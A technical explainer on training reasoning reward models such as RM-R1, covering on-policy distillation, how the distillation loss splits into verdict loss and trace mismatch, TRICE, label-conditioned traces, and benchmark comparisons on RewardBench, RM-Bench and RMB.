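On-policy distillation is the practical version of DAgger for language models. The student writes the text, and the teacher shows what it would have done at every token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, developed it by treating distillation as imitation learning with an expert who can answer questions. Earlier methods, including ImitKD from 2020, had trained on a mixture of fixed text and the student's own. Agarwal and colleagues combined the options in one loss:

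$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of $y$. At $\lambda = 0$, all the text comes from a fixed dataset, and at $\lambda = 1$, the student writes all of it. $D$ can be chosen independently of $\lambda$. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depended on the task, and that those closer to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$ often gave better but less varied text.

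The experiments tested the method on T5 students with 77 million to 800 million parameters, using a teacher with about 3 billion. Averaged over the student sizes, the method improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as the baseline distillation methods did for summaries, 1.7 times as much for translation and 1.9 times as much for arithmetic. These outputs are much shorter than modern reasoning traces. The results support training on the student's own text, but they don't show that the benefit grows with length.

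A simpler version appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, by an American AI company. The student writes an answer, the teacher reads it in a single pass, and each token earns a reward:

$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if lower. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability according to its reward. On average, this reduces $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, the direction that favours keeping to one good method. Each token's update uses only its own reward, because including the rewards of later tokens brought no improvement in the company's tests.

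In the table, a student judging the two answers to 17 × 6 writes "60 plus 52 is 112" and chooses response B. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |
| 52 | 0.60 | 0.003 | −5.30 |
| 112 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The penalty falls on 52, where the mistake happened, and not on the wrong verdict, because B is the natural conclusion once the trace has reached 112. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict would show only that the judgment went wrong somewhere.

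Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer. This works well for a judge as long as the verdict follows from the trace. It also means the student can improve only by learning to avoid the early mistake, unless the teacher would correct it later in the trace.

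### What it costs and how well it works

Thinking Machines Lab quotes the following results from the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Both further methods started from a student already trained on a teacher's traces.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

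On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computing time. The comparison leaves out the computing time used to create the teacher, and it doesn't show what more off-policy traces would have achieved.

The company's own experiment addresses the second point. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 prompts with traces from another model, QwQ-32B. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the earlier training, the company estimated that ordinary distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs one-ninth of the computation if the off-policy traces already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher still has to generate them.

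Those ratios appear to cover only the step from 60% to 70%. Including the first 400,000 traces on both sides, and the compute used to generate them, would reduce the saving from 30 times to about 4.4 times. The 2-million-prompt result is extrapolated rather than measured in a training run. The company also offers a training service on which customers can run the method. The on-policy stage used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, while the off-policy traces came from QwQ-32B, so the student generating its own text may not account for the whole gain.

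*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses self-distillation to score the student's own text token by token, so it needs no outside teacher. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the method did better than both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and it used tokens nearly 8 times as efficiently as GRPO. The model had to be reasonably capable to begin with.

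On-policy distillation usually follows ordinary distillation rather than replacing it. The teacher can't reward a kind of step that the student never writes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore began with students that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab likewise says that new knowledge has to come from other training first. If RM-R1 used on-policy distillation, its first stage would still have to teach the layout of tags, criteria and verdict.

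None of these experiments trained a reward model. The method would also be difficult to apply to RM-R1, because its teachers, Claude and o3, supplied only finished traces, without the token probabilities the method needs. An open model would have to replace them.

The teacher's mistakes would also need different treatment. In RM-R1's recipe, the researchers could replace a trace that reached the wrong verdict. When the teacher only scores the student's text, it writes no trace to replace, and a teacher that was wrong on a quarter of the pairs would push the student towards the same wrong verdicts. Researchers could drop those pairs or, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, add a reward for the result to the teacher's scores. For a judge, that reward could depend on whether the verdict matches the label, which would also restore the missing penalty on a wrong verdict.

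## What does the loss optimise in a reward model?

Rewarding the right verdict would bring training closer to what a reward model is for. Chen and colleagues define RM-R1's task as maximising the probability that the verdict $\hat{l}$ equals the label $l$, averaged over the preference data:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_a,\, y_b,\, l)}\left[\Pr(\hat{l} = l)\right]$$

The distillation loss measures something else, the negative log-likelihood of the whole target text $y = r \oplus l$, trace and label together:

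$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula conditions only on the prompt $x$, but a judge needs both responses as input to compare them. The task definition includes both responses, so $x$ in the loss almost certainly means the whole input, and Anugraha and colleagues define $x$ that way. From here on, $x$ means the prompt together with both responses.

### The verdict's share of the loss

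For one judgment, the loss splits into a part for the trace and a part for the verdict:

$$-\log p_\theta(r, l \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(l \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a trace has 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, and the student gives the verdict after it a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05 nats. The trace then contributes 200 nats, and the verdict makes up 0.025% of the total. Even if the student gave the verdict a probability of only 50%, its loss would be 0.69 nats, or 0.35% of the total.

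The training signal also comes mostly from the trace. If every trace token had a loss of 0.5 nats, each token's score would receive a push of 0.39. These pushes would total 157 over the whole trace, compared with 0.05 for the verdict.

These figures understate how much of the loss relates to accuracy, because some tokens in the trace largely determine the verdict. Once a student judging the answers to 17 × 6 has written 102, it will probably choose response A. But the loss gives that token no more weight than it gives the choice between "plus" and "+".

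A trainer could give the verdict more weight. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) offers indirect support. It compares several ways of adding rationales to training, and only one, called Align, consistently beat training on labels alone. Align has adjustable weights for the label and the rationale, and the paper concludes that the label needs a strong weight. However, the tested models answered without writing a rationale first, so the result may not apply to a judge whose verdict follows from its trace.

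### Three terms

The product rule also works in the opposite order, with the verdict first:

$$p_\theta(r, l \mid x) = p_\theta(l \mid x)\; p_\theta(r \mid x, l)$$

The first factor is the probability that the student reaches verdict $l$ by any trace at all:

$$p_\theta(l \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(l \mid x, r)$$

This is the quantity in Chen and colleagues' goal. The second factor describes which traces the student writes when it reaches $l$.

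Now let $q(r \mid x, l)$ be the distribution that the training traces for this record come from. Averaging the loss over $q$ leaves the first factor unchanged, since it doesn't depend on $r$. The second factor splits into an entropy and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the loss on any sampled text does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(r, l \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(l \mid x)}_{\text{verdict loss}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r \mid x, l) \,\|\, p_\theta(r \mid x, l)\big)}_{\text{mismatch of reasons}} + \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{irreducible variety}}$$

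The verdict loss depends only on how often the student reaches the label. The mismatch of reasons compares the teacher's and student's traces for the same verdict. It penalises differences in both argument and wording, even when the student soundly proves the right answer in its own way. The irreducible variety is the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change.

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so the distillation loss is an upper bound on the verdict loss. The two losses are equal only if the teacher always writes the same trace for a given input and the student writes exactly that trace whenever it reaches the right verdict. Subtracting the teacher's entropy from the distillation loss gives a closer bound, which equals the verdict loss whenever the student's traces for the right verdict have the same distribution as the teacher's.

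For long traces, the bound gives almost no information about accuracy. The loss for the whole judgment would have to be below 0.69 nats to guarantee that the student chooses the label more than half the time. Over 400 tokens, that is 0.0017 nats per token, about 300 times lower than in the example above. Subtracting the entropy would help, but Claude and o3 supply text without probabilities, so Chen and colleagues couldn't have calculated the entropy.

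A perfect imitator would minimise the loss and also meet the goal, because it would always choose the label on the training pairs. For any other student, a lower loss does not necessarily mean better performance on the goal.

### Two students

In the earlier example with two answers to 17 × 6, the label is A. Suppose two students can each write only three traces: one in the teacher's wording, one that reaches 102 by a different valid method, and one with a wrong sum. The teacher always writes the first. Both students choose A with probability 0.9 after the first trace, 0.95 after the second and 0.1 after the third.

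| | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the teacher's wording | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability of another sound route | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a wrong sum | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Loss on the teacher's text | 2.41 | 0.80 |
| of which verdict loss | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| of which mismatch of reasons | 2.26 | 0.19 |
| Verdict accuracy | 86% | 54% |

Student 1 is a much better judge than Student 2, whose verdicts are barely better than chance. Student 1 still has three times the loss, because the loss heavily penalises it for not using the teacher's wording.

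The loss on the verdict token wouldn't distinguish the two students either. Both choose A with probability 0.9 after the teacher's trace, so both have a loss of 0.11 nats on that token. This loss measures how well a student predicts the verdict after a good trace written by the teacher. In use, the student has to write the trace too, and student 2 gets the sum wrong 45% of the time.

Training student 1 further would reduce its loss without improving its judgments much. Suppose the probability of the teacher's wording rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and the other two traces share the rest in the same proportions as before. The loss falls to 0.80, the same as student 2's, but accuracy rises only from 86% to 88%, because most of the probability that moved came from another sound argument.

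A reasoning reward model with a lower distillation loss can be less accurate, so it is better to choose between versions by comparing their verdicts on new pairs. The numbers in the example are invented, and loss and accuracy may often improve together in practice, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

### Training on the verdict loss with traces

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, found a way to train on the first term alone while still having the model write traces. They treat the trace as a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but the data doesn't record. Their objective is the logarithm of $p_\theta(l \mid x)$, which adds up every possible trace. No one can list all the traces, but the gradient is simple when each trace states its answer, so that $p_\theta(l \mid x, r)$ is either 0 or 1:

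$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(l \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x, l)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

To improve the verdict, the trainer should apply the negative log-likelihood loss to the student's own correct traces, in the proportions in which the student writes them. If the training traces come from $p_\theta(r \mid x, l)$, the mismatch of reasons in the three-term identity is zero, its minimum, so it contributes no gradient and the gradient of the loss equals that of the verdict loss.

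Phan and colleagues call their method TRICE. It approximates this distribution by keeping one trace per question in memory:

1. A model writes the first trace for each question, possibly with the correct answer as a hint.
2. During training, the student writes a new trace without the hint.
3. If the new trace reaches the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored trace stays.
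4. Training raises the probability of the stored traces that are correct.

A refined version also learns from the failures. If the student succeeds about 90% of the time, a new correct trace gets a weight of 0.1. When an attempt fails, training raises the probability of the stored trace with full weight and lowers the probability of the failed one with a weight of 0.9. These weights reduce the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

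The researchers tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained a sequence of input vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, for a single answer and for the most common of 40 answers.

| Training method | Single answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| Human-written traces | 58.6% | 73.8% |
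| TRICE | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| TRICE, starting from human-written examples | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| Rejection sampling from the current student | 77.9% | 87.0% |

In the table, rejection sampling beats TRICE on this test, although Phan and colleagues write that TRICE outperforms it. TRICE was ahead on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied tasks, averaging 72.8% to rejection sampling's 64.6%. The two methods estimate the same gradient, so the more relevant comparison is with human-written traces, which both beat by a wide margin. The researchers suggest that the standard loss may put more weight on style than substance, because it takes far more information to encode how someone expresses an argument than to encode the argument itself. In the identity, the information about expression is part of the mismatch of reasons. The explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't separate style from other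 differences between the traces.

For a judge, the verdict loss, like a filter on the verdict, rewards bad traces that happen to end in the label. About 8% of student 2's correct verdicts follow a wrong sum, and TRICE would reinforce those traces along with the sound ones. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Judging the Justification* that two judges with the same accuracy can have very different traces behind their correct verdicts, and that a reward for the verdict can't distinguish them. The mismatch term can distinguish them if the teacher's traces are sound. It is therefore a drawback for a user who only needs verdicts, but may benefit one who relies on the reasons.

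The verdict loss also differs slightly from RM-R1's stated goal, which is the probability of the right verdict and not its logarithm. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(l \mid x) = p_\theta(l \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(l \mid x)$$

Maximising the probability therefore gives little weight to pairs the student usually gets wrong. Phan and colleagues argue that STaR has this problem, and that a model trained this way may stop learning from hard questions. RM-R1's reinforcement learning stage is also close to the stated goal. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is $2p_\theta(l \mid x) - 1$, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The student writes seven judgments per pair, and training compares each reward with the group's average. On a pair the student judges correctly 10% of the time, all seven judgments are wrong 48%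 of the time, and the rewards are then equal and provide no training signal.

The logarithm gives more weight to hard pairs, including those that are hard because their label is wrong. If a student rightly gives a wrong label a probability of 1%, the verdict loss pushes it towards that label 100 times as hard as the stated goal does. Either objective could do harm when training on conversation, where people often disagree about which answer is better.

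### What label-conditioned traces teach

Whoever writes a label-conditioned trace already knows the verdict, but the student has to generate its trace without knowing it. For example, a label-conditioned trace for 17 × 6 might begin "Response A is correct" and then work out the product. To predict this text, the student has to choose between A and B at the second word, before it has calculated anything, and the rest of the trace can only justify that choice.

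Suppose a trace's opening states that A is better. A student that can't judge the pair at a glance gives A a probability of about 0.5 there, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The verdict at the end then adds almost no loss, because the opening already states it. A student that copied such traces perfectly would in effect choose first and explain afterwards, and the trace wouldn't improve its accuracy. This is an inference from the loss that nobody has tested in RM-R1.

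RM-R1's layout probably offers some protection in mathematics and code, where the solution comes before the comparison. In conversation, a writer that knows the label can choose and weight the criteria to favour the labelled response. The student would then have to effectively choose a response when setting the weights, without naming it. A filter for early statements of the answer would miss this.

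The closest test comes from mathematics. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* compares answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the student trained on answer-blind traces scored 95.1% and the one trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 78.9%. On AIME, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.

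The students did pick up the habit of committing early. The paper counts how often the final answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning:

| Model that wrote the text | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in the training traces | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Student, on new test problems | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| Student, on problems that all the models solved | 35.8% | 45.2% |

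In the last two rows, the columns refer to how the teacher wrote the training traces, since neither student saw the answers to the test problems. The original model's rate on all the test problems was 38.7%. The difference shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when measured in characters from the start, because the student trained on answer-conditioned traces writes longer texts. That student also produced no answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

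A further experiment links stating the answer early to the harm. In the 438 traces that gave the answer early, the researchers deleted only the line where it first appeared. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, compared with 94.0% for traces of the same problems by a writer who was not given the answer.

The instruction affected the student's score more than showing the answer did. The student scored 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, and 93.7% and 94.3% with two neutral instructions that didn't ask for reasoning towards the answer. RM-R1's correction step resembles the prompt that led to the lower score.

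The paper also tested an arrangement like RM-R1's, using answer-conditioned traces only for problems where the first attempts had failed. When these traces made up 46% of the training set, adding them lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%. When they made up 28% of a second model's training set, its score fell from 92.2% to 90.7%. RM-R1's share is about a quarter, close to the second mixture, so a small drop seems more likely than a large one, if mathematics is any guide.

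The harm may not extend to a judge, which chooses between options. On multiple-choice tests, the same two Qwen3-8B students did about equally well, with 54.8% and 54.0% on MMLU and 37.6% and 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond. The paper concludes that the harm is confined to tasks that require a derivation. But these students had trained on mathematics, so the result doesn't show what answer-conditioned traces for multiple-choice questions would do. Judging two mathematical solutions also often requires a derivation.

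*JPO* (2026) studies a task closer to judging, in which a student predicts the outcomes of criminal cases. A teacher that saw both the case and the court's judgment wrote explanations for the student. At first, the teacher started from the judgment and argued backwards. Requiring it to reason forwards from the facts improved the student's predictions of criminal sentences. It also made the student respond better to altered cases, in which legal experts had changed one decisive fact, such as the amount of a drug. A reward model could be tested in the same way, by correcting an error in the rejected response and checking whether the verdict changes.

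Like early commitment, frequent self-correction may be a sign that the teacher was given the label. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, the student trained on unfiltered traces corrected itself 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.15 for the student trained on traces that no longer mentioned the known diagnosis. The paper suggests that the unfiltered traces taught the student to argue against its own reasoning, as the teacher did when the diagnosis it had received contradicted its analysis. The extra self-correction may therefore reflect information that the student never had, rather than more careful reasoning.

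A model that writes traces can also give a final answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In an early version of their method, Phan and colleagues trained a second model to propose traces when given the correct answer. It learned to reason almost exactly like a model without the answer, then wrote the correct answer at the end, whatever the reasoning had shown. The divergence between the two models was 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. Such a trace might miscalculate 17 × 6 as 112 and still choose A. A student trained on it would learn that the verdict need not follow from the trace.

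Wrong labels make this worse, because a model that sees the label before writing its reasoning may well argue for the worse response. When *One Student, Many Teachers* put a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt, the teacher ended with that answer 59.1% of the time.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It used label-conditioned rationales to train models that judge whether an image suits a persuasive message, and these rationales were similar in meaning to those the teachers wrote without the label. But the comparison covered only cases where the teachers had predicted the label correctly, so it leaves out the kind of pairs for which RM-R1 uses label-conditioned traces. The paper also says it can't rule out after-the-fact justification.

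### Losses without a trace

Scalar reward models avoid the problem because they have no reasons to match. Their usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores $s_a$ and $s_b$ into the probability that response A is preferred:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_a - s_b))}$$

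The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the response labelled as better. If that is response A, and the model scores A at 3.1 and response B at −1.4, the difference is 4.5, the probability of A is 0.989 and the loss is 0.011 nats. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the difference or the loss, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

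Zhang and colleagues train their scalar baseline with a different loss, binary cross-entropy. The model gives each solution a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $-\log s$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1-s)$ for an incorrect one. This loss requires each solution to be labelled correct or incorrect, while the Bradley–Terry loss requires only a label for which of two responses is better.

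Answer-only fine-tuning keeps the language model's ordinary output but removes the trace, so the target is just A or B. If the model gives almost no probability to any other token, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p_\theta(\text{A} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(z_{\text{A}} - z_{\text{B}}))}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores of two tokens in place of the scores of two responses. The remaining difference is that a scalar model scores each response separately, while a judge reads both together. The judge can compare them directly, but its verdict may depend on which response comes first, whereas swapping the responses can't change the scalar model's preference.

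In both methods, the whole loss is verdict loss, so every update trains the model to predict the verdict. But the model can't work on the problem in writing. It has to reach its preference in a single pass through the network, which may be enough for 17 × 6 but not for a long proof. It also learns from much less information, since a label with two possible values carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, while a trace can show the student which steps lead to the verdict. Distillation adds terms to the loss that don't measure the verdict, in the hope that a student that writes traces will reach a lower verdict loss than one that can't, and only experiments can show whether it does.

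### Reading out a score

RM-R1 ends each judgment with A or B, but ranking many answers is easier with a number. The probability of the verdict token is the natural choice because it distinguishes a confident verdict from a close one, but after a trace this probability is $p_\theta(l \mid x, r)$, which depends on the trace the student happened to write. Student 1 gives A a probability of 0.9 or more after either sound trace, but 0.1 after the trace with the wrong sum.

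Zhang and colleagues therefore average the probability over $K$ traces that the model samples for the same input:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta(l \mid x, r_i), \qquad r_i \sim p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

The student samples each trace with probability $p_\theta(r \mid x)$, so the expected value of this average is the sum over all traces that defines $p_\theta(l \mid x)$. More samples make the estimate more precise. For student 1, the true value is 0.86, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 with a single trace and 0.045 with the 32 traces that Zhang and colleagues use.

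This score depends only on the first term of the identity. Two students with the same $p_\theta(l \mid x)$ would get the same average score in the long run, even if they wrote very differently, so matching the teacher's wording doesn't directly affect the score.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution makes an arithmetic mistake while simplifying the equation of a line. The scalar model scored the solution at 0.827, while the model with rationales gave an average of 0.438. Each trace usually determines the verdict, so the individual probabilities tend to be near 0 or 1. If they all were, 0.438 would mean that 14 of the 32 traces accepted the faulty solution. The average is below 0.5, which correctly marks the solution as wrong, and it also shows how uncertain the model was, which a single trace would not have shown.

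When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, averaging them is nearly the same as counting votes. Phan and colleagues show that the most common answer is an estimate of the one with the highest $p_\theta(l \mid x)$. On GSM8K, voting helped the model trained on human-written traces most, raising its accuracy by 15.2 points, compared with 7.6 for TRICE. Some of the accuracy that model lost by imitating human traces was evidently due to noise in single answers. Voting recovered it but required generating 40 answers instead of one.

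Taking the majority of several judgments improves accuracy only when a student chooses the correct label more than half the time. With five judgments, student 1's accuracy on the multiplication pair rises from 86% to 98%, while student 2's rises only from 54% to 58%. If a student chooses the correct label for a pair just 40% of the time, a vote of five lowers its accuracy to 32%, and more votes lower it further.

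## How much does training on traces improve a reward model?

Nearly all of the distillation loss comes from the trace, so only experiments can show whether distillation improves the verdicts. The cleanest test is to train two copies of one model on the same preference pairs, one with traces and verdicts and the other with verdicts alone. Researchers then compare how often each copy chooses the response labelled as better in new pairs. Chen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, the largest of RM-R1's starting models, and measured accuracy on three public benchmarks.

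### The benchmarks

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content regardless of style, using 1,327 items on chat, safety, mathematics and code at three levels of difficulty. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios, and in some of its 25,845 items the judge must pick the best of several responses instead of the better of two. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two benchmarks and less on RMB.

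Small differences on these tests are weak evidence that one model is better. The overall RewardBench score is the plain average of the four categories, so the smallest category, with 358 pairs, counts as much as the largest, with 1,431. For a judge that scores around 90% on RewardBench, the choice of test pairs alone gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. The error could be as large as 1.3 points on RM-Bench and is well under one point on RMB. Retraining the same model would add variation, which none of the papers below measure for their main comparisons.

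The scores in this section come from papers first posted in 2024 and 2025. In Chen and colleagues' tables, the best RewardBench score is 95.1%, from a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, and the best RMB score is 73.8%, from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an RM-Bench score of 86.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model used as a judge. These scores are useful for comparing training methods, but they don't show how well the best judges do in 2026, because stronger general models have come out since.

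### Traces against answers alone

The first two rows of the table are the controlled comparison. The other rows use all of the roughly 72,000 training pairs.

| Training | Pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | About 9,000 | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Traces with verdicts | About 9,000 | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.1% |
| Answers only | All | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
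| Traces, then answers only | All | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | All | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The averages in the first two rows are the means of the three scores. Chen and colleagues report averages of 76.6% and 79.2%, which don't quite match their figures.

With 9,000 pairs, traces raised the average by 2.3 points, and three quarters of that gain came from RMB. The 0.2-point gain on RewardBench is well within the sampling error, and the 1.5-point gain on RM-Bench could also be chance. The 5.1-point gain on RMB is too large to be explained by the choice of test items, although each row seems to come from a single training run.

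More answers didn't make up for the missing traces. With eight times as many pairs, answer-only fine-tuning gained 2.1 points on RewardBench but lost 1.0 on RMB, and its average was still below that of the model with 9,000 traces. The larger answer-only run was 1.9 points ahead of that model on RewardBench, so using that benchmark alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

For the fourth row, Chen and colleagues took the distilled model and trained it on bare answers. Its RMB score fell from 72.0% to 65.4%, slightly below that of the models that had never seen a trace. The gain on RMB therefore seems to depend on the model writing a trace each time it judges, rather than on better judgment that remains after distillation.

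The controlled comparison therefore also changes two things at once, the text the model learns from and the text it writes in use. An untrained model can also write a trace when prompted. Chen and colleagues' tables give the untrained Qwen model's score only for RewardBench, where it is 85.8%, so they don't show how much of the RMB gain would have come from prompting alone. The traces also contain information from Claude and o3 that the labels don't, so the two copies received different amounts of supervision from the same pairs.

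### The reinforcement learning stage

In the second stage, the student writes its own judgments and learns from whether they were right. Chen and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the student as it was at the end of distillation. The divergence is a penalty for moving away from that starting point, which discourages the student from drifting into strange text that happens to earn rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.001 the penalty is mild. A student that had moved 50 nats away over a whole judgment would pay 0.05, while turning a wrong verdict into a right one gains 2.

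The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the seven judgments on a pair from each judgment's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the seven rewards. If five of the seven are right, the average is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgment gets a value of +0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in a judgment according to that one value, so a correct multiplication in a judgment that went wrong later gets the same −1.58 as the mistake.

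The length of a judgment also matters less than in distillation, because GRPO in RM-R1 averages over the tokens of each judgment and so gives long and short ones the same total weight. But the GRPO stage needs far more text. One pass over its 64,000 pairs requires 448,000 judgments, compared with the 8,700 traces that the teachers wrote for distillation.

Reinforcement learning raised the distilled model's scores by 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB. Distillation had thus already produced most of the advantage on RMB, and the second stage mainly helped on the other two. But the second stage also added 64,000 new pairs. The model in the fourth row of the table was trained on the same pairs, using distillation followed by answer-only fine-tuning. RM-R1 scores 3.4 points higher than that model on average, with differences of 0.2 on RewardBench, 2.4 on RM-Bench and 7.6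 on RMB.

That comparison favours reinforcement learning, because the model trained the other way had stopped writing traces. A stricter test would have had Claude and o3 write traces for the other 64,000 pairs, then continued training the student on them with the ordinary loss. This would show whether the student gained from training on its own judgments or only from seeing more pairs while still writing traces.

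### Reinforcement learning without distillation

The teacher's traces might be unnecessary if reinforcement learning is what matters. Chen and colleagues tested this on RewardBench by starting reinforcement learning directly from the untrained 32B model, then adding parts of the RM-R1 prompt one at a time.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
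| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| The same, with grading criteria | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| The same, with criteria and task types | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Reinforcement learning with the full prompt accounts for 5.0 of the 5.6 points that RM-R1 gains over the untrained model. Distillation adds the other 0.6, about the size of the standard error. It lowered the reasoning score by 1.1 points, although Chen and colleagues write that it improves performance "across all axes". Its clearest benefit is in ordinary chat, where it added 3.0 points (about 11 of the 358 pairs) and almost reversed the drop caused by reinforcement learning alone.

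The last step in the table also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the runs without distillation were additionally rewarded for using the right format and RM-R1 was not. Traces also made the least difference on RewardBench in the first comparison. If distillation adds more than half a point, the gain would probably show on RMB, but Chen and colleagues report no RMB score for reinforcement learning without distillation.

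The 14B model's training curves give another reason to distil first. Without distillation, the judgments grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the drop may be due to overfitting. With distillation, the judgments started long, became more concise and then lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly. The two runs used different reward formulas, so their curves aren't comparable point by point, and a single run of each doesn't show how often training becomes unstable. Still, if a method sometimes collapses late in training, that is a practical problem even if its best checkpoint is nearly as good.

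### Traces about something else

Chen and colleagues also trained judges without using distilled judgments. They took three of the student models that DeepSeek had trained on its 800,000 general examples and trained them directly with reinforcement learning on preference pairs.

| Starting model | Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 8,700 judging traces | 7B | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 73.9% |
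| DeepSeek's distilled student | 7B | 80.1% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 69.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 8,700 judging traces | 14B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled student | 14B | 88.9% | 81.5% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 8,700 judging traces | 32B | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek's distilled student | 32B | 90.9% | 83.9% | 69.8% | 81.5% |

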